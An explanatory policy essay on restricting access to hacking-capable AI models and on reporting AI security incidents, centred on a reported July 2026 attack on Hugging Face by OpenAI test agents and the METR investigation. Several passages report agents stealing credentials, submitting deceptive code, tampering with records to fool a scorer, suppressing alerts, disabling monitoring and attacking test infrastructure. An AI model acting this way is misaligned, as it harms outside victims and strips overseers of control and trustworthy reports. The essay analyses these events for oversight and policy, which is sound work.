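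Restricting a model makes less sense once an equally capable one is free to download, because attackers can use the free one and the restrictions mainly inconvenience people who obey the rules. Companies could reasonably relax safeguards on older models as open ones catch up, while keeping them strict on the newest.

### Early access for selected defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives chosen defenders a strong model, Mythos Preview, before attackers have anything similar. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million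 in donations to open-source security groups.

Within two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect over 100 million people.

Choosing partners on that basis is sensible if only a few can have access, because a repair to widely used software also protects users who aren't partners. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and about 200 partners would be at most 0.1% of them. A regional hospital without access may benefit from Microsoft's patches, but it gets no help with software that it wrote itself or bought from a small supplier.

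The project has found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers have fixed them, which limits what early access alone can achieve. Anthropic wants to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to repairing them. In August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). But credits pay for a model's work, and a volunteer with a backlog of reports may need another person to review them.

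The same announcement extended indirect access to Mythos 5 through the product Claude Security. Customers can have the model scan code and receive a description of each flaw with a suggested fix, but they can't tell it to write an exploit. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns. An attacker who managed to submit a copy of somebody else's open-source program would get a valuable list of flaws, even without the exploits. Still, Claude Security reaches many more defenders than Glasswing does and gives each of them far less opportunity to misuse the model.

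### Verified users

OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview at the time, while OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now calls its two levels of access Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic has since set up a similar scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

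| Scheme | Who can join | What they can do | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | organisations and individuals with a paid account | analyse attacks, confirm flaws | people who won't or can't prove their identity |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users each | develop exploits, carry out authorised tests | independent researchers, and new firms without recognised credentials |
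| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | approved individuals and organisations | most defensive work | people who won't or can't prove their identity |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | approved individuals and organisations | advanced research and testing | defenders whose authorised work isn't advanced enough |

Anthropic also has an access level for teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Foreign organisations may be reluctant to explain their most sensitive systems to US officials, even if the rules allow them to apply.

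A company that first applies for access during an attack may get approval only after the damage is done. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but July's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. Red Team Access should take two weeks but was taking longer because of high demand. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data, so a victim that must keep its logs private may still prefer an open model.

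Identity checks show who somebody is, which is only a rough guide to what they will do. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and a testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A record of finding flaws shows skill and some cooperation, but evidently doesn't prove honesty. One criminal in Anthropic's September review claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

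Criminals can also steal an approved user's access. In one case from the same group, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In response, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on 15 December. These rules should help, though they are easier for a bank to follow than for a volunteer.

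Verifying users does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own, and OpenAI acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry added risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In a later test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on that model. It may behave better, and the tests were designed to tempt models into cheating, but a defender who runs it against a real network has good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to isolate and monitor it.

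### Company thresholds for hacking ability

AI companies also decide in advance how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection. OpenAI has two relevant thresholds, "High" and "Critical". According to TechInformed's summary, a model reaches "High" if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. A model reaches "Critical" if it can do such work against many hardened targets by itself. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level.

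Because Astra reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI held back parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then made the model broadly available to the public on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and it planned to add other approved defenders later. It warned everyone else that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

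A threshold like this triggers protections but doesn't settle who should have access. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* drew attention to this in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after delaying Astra. Both decisions were consistent with OpenAI's rules, because GPT-5.6-Cyber had reached only the High level. The threshold's wording also leaves the company a lot of discretion, since "many" hardened systems could mean five or five hundred.

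OpenAI's rules are typical in this respect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

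Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Several companies also judged their own risks relative to competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. The study examined written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests, and some rules have changed since. But outsiders can't easily hold a company to a promise that it "may consider" a pause. California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague.

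### Removing attack material from an open model

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't verify users or filter their requests, so any lasting safeguard has to be part of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

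The removal lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. That may seriously hinder an attacker who needs many steps to succeed in a row. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its previous one.

The result fits Zhuo and colleagues' argument that filtering training data leaves the underlying ability mostly intact. Anthropic likewise attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complex software. To remove much more of the skill, a developer would probably have to make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for. People who download the model can also train it on the material that was filtered out.

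Filtering gives attackers and defenders the same slightly weaker version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Defenders lose some capability, but unlike a filter on a company's servers, this filtering affects every copy of the model. A licence gives much less protection because a criminal would ignore its conditions. TechInformed reported that the licence for the earlier Kimi K3 lets people use, modify and distribute the model, with extra conditions for some businesses.

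### How long a head start lasts

If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, defenders who got Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have expected to lose their advantage between early August and early November. The actual timing was uncertain. Kimi K3 had not quite caught up, since it did somewhat worse than Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. K3.1 Pro's much higher score on a test chosen by Moonshot suggests that it came closer, but that is a different test.

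Wide access to closed models may shorten the lead. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. If the accusation is true, Moonshot learned from a model without having its parameters, and even though Anthropic had blocked its hacking functions for the public. Anthropic's September review also mentions one illicit case of this kind involving its strongest models. A company that wants to protect its lead therefore has to watch for customers who copy a model's behaviour, as well as those who want to use it for attacks.

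Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Suppose a partner reports a serious flaw on the first day of early access. The maker fixes it within 30 days, Anthropic's deadline from January 2027, and a typical owner takes another three months to install the patch. That owner is protected against the flaw after four months, which is when an open model arrives if the lead is at its shortest. With a seven-month lead, a typical owner would have patches in time for flaws reported in the first three months, but flaws reported later would still be open on most machines when attackers got a comparable model.

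Actual repairs have often been slower, and at the end of November most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no confirmed patch. Giving early access to more people who search for flaws would probably add to this backlog. It would be better to use the time to pay maintainers to review fixes and to help hospitals and utilities install them.

The process starts again with each stronger model, which may find flaws that the previous one missed. Project Glasswing could therefore give well-known software a short head start on attackers each time. This wouldn't help people with an old camera or router whose maker has gone out of business, because nobody will write the patch.

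## Reporting AI security incidents openly

A security incident is an actual or attempted break-in. Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws in software. The security profession has separate practices for telling people that an intruder has already read their files, and since July's attack on Hugging Face, AI companies have had to decide which of those practices to adopt.

### After an ordinary break-in

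Breach-notification laws require an organisation to tell people when it loses control of their personal data. California passed the first such American state law in 2002, and every other state has followed. The European Union's data protection rules normally give an organisation 72 hours to inform the authorities. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that the American laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The benefit may be small because people who get these notices can do little except change their passwords and watch their bank accounts.

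Defenders also share warning signs, such as the internet address behind an attack or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Banks, hospitals and power companies have formed groups to do this, and members can warn one another within hours without naming the victim.

Many organisations publish a post-mortem after a security incident, explaining what went wrong and what they changed. METR (2026) did this in August for two of its own incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a lot of credit. In May, somebody tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and described them so that others could learn.

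Breach laws put the duty to report on the victim, because human intruders don't report themselves. But when an AI agent breaks in during a test, its developer is a known company with detailed records of what the agent did and why. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its servers, but only OpenAI had a record of the agents' reasoning. A reporting rule for AI incidents therefore has to cover the developer as well as the victim.

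### Air accidents

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. It can demand records, choose which questions to investigate and publish its own report. The airline and the manufacturer take part because they know the aircraft best, but they can't stop the board from publishing. In return, nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it safer for companies and crews to be frank.

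The US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board on roughly this model in 2022. The board could not compel anyone to cooperate, but Microsoft cooperated after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email. In 2024 the board published a report that called the company's security culture inadequate. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so no such body was in place to investigate July's attack.

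### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed terms with METR for an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages that agents had exchanged in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Answers to these last three questions would be the most useful for preventing another attack.

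METR had asked for much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposed letting outside researchers run every model involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI had already withdrawn the main model, even from its own researchers.

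Access improved during the investigation. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted the limits of this sample in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it only wanted a favourable report, but it still decided how much access to give.

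METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It needed the access because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. AI agents did most of the reading and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

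The errors could also favour the agents under investigation. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent check the summary, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem. METR found no sign of deliberate lying, but warned that its anecdotes might be too charitable.

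OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model, and allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This is a valuable assurance against undisclosed deletions, but it can't cover records the investigators never saw.

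### The argument over terms

Critics complained that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had chosen the dates, limited the questions and controlled what the public could read. They also pointed out that OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. Some wanted a law requiring companies to accept an investigator with the access and editorial freedom of an air-accident board.

METR acknowledged that it knew its work might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It still stands by its conclusions and considers the investigation a strong precedent.

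The worry about discouraging openness is reasonable as long as companies can refuse to be investigated. OpenAI could have published only its own account, and the public would know much less about why the agents attacked. But this is also a good argument for compulsory investigations, because an investigator whom companies can't turn away doesn't have to worry about being invited back. Microsoft's case suggests that a company may cooperate even with a severe investigator, but the government is a major Microsoft customer, and METR has no comparable influence over OpenAI.

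### What the rules require

By December 2026 AI companies faced a mixture of legal duties and promises.

| Arrangement | What it involves | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | companies report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | yes |
| EU AI Act | developers of the most capable models report serious incidents "without undue delay" | yes |
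| EU code of practice | signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | no, but it is one way to comply with the Act |
| White House accord | companies hire an outside auditor by 31 December | no |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR staff get employee-like access | no law requires it |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | the state seeks penalties and a court order | only if the state wins |

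The binding rules might not have covered July's attack. SB-53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with records mainly to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could disagree about whether that provision applies. The EU Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so the attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering the attack, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

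These reports also go to officials rather than the public. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. This confidentiality may encourage candour, but it doesn't help other developers who need to know quickly what to look for.

OpenAI announced July's attack a day after recognising its own agents' role, so a reporting deadline would not have led to a much earlier announcement. A duty to report near misses could have made more difference. OpenAI's agents had been getting around its controls since May, and a report then would have given outsiders a chance to ask why the tests were continuing.

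### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after the Hugging Face hack, using general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than waiting for a law written for such attacks. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

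The complaint's most important allegation for incident reporting is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has tested this, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident. If the allegation is true, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, and the state learned of the rest by using powers that METR doesn't have. Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena in September.

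The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty for 80 incidents would be at most $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. An order to change how the company tests its models might matter more than either sum.

The suit could make companies either more or less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's own admission in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so a cautious lawyer might advise publishing less. But he also faults OpenAI for incidents it allegedly left out, which makes hiding them risky. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by following aviation's example and keeping a safety investigator's conclusions out of damages suits, while leaving companies liable for misleading the public.

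### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed in September, is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. Six companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January, so an auditor might start before there is anything definite to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

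Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can certify accounts against agreed rules, but an AI auditor has no such rules and can only offer a judgement, which other experts can't assess unless they see the evidence.

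Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how hard it is to provide that evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

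Anthropic soon used that power to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment concerned the pace of AI research, not a break-in, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to share the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR's evaluators had much more access than in the earlier review, but the public had to take more of their conclusions on trust.

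In September Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and said that their role would include reporting incidents. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority is stronger, because a bank can't remove its supervisor for finding something embarrassing. An evaluator's independence will remain doubtful as long as an AI company can remove it for that reason. Amodei's November essay proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, which could fix this weakness if the law also protected their right to publish.

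### What an incident report can do

Owners who receive a patch notice know what to install. Nobody can send out a similar fix for a model's readiness to attack other companies when it gets stuck, so a report of that behavior has to be useful in other ways.

Open reporting can warn the people affected. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder. The owners of stolen credentials need to be warned quickly, and before the public gets the details, so they can revoke them.

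Open reporting can also prompt other developers to check for the same failure, as OpenAI's announcement did at Anthropic. METR also scanned its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. A private report to one regulator would probably not have prompted these searches. Governments may also need a way to pass on such warnings, and Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China.

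Finally, a report can correct public claims. Early accounts said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. METR's finding about the scorer corrected this, which matters because locking up the answers would not have removed the agents' main motive. Anthropic made another useful correction when it retracted its first, milder judgement of its own incidents. Outsiders could see what had changed only because the company had published that first judgement.

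### What to leave out

Some details would help attackers more than anyone else. A report should not include a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, or credentials that still work. The company can publish more once owners have installed the fix or revoked the credentials. Victims' names and private data may need longer protection. METR, for example, left out search terms that would have identified outside services nobody had yet publicly connected to the attack.

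It is harder to decide what to publish about monitoring. Other developers need to know why a monitor missed an attack, but a precise account of what the monitor misses could help an attacker, or a future model trained on it, avoid detection. Companies could share the precise account privately, as banks do with warning signs, and publish the general lesson.

Trade secrecy is the reason for redaction most open to abuse, because outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a training method or the company's reputation. Companies should always publish the number of incidents, their dates, the kinds of system the agents reached and whether anyone stopped them, since these facts reveal little about how to build a better model. If the cause of an incident lies in confidential training data, a government investigator could read the full record and state publicly whether the redactions change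 the conclusions.
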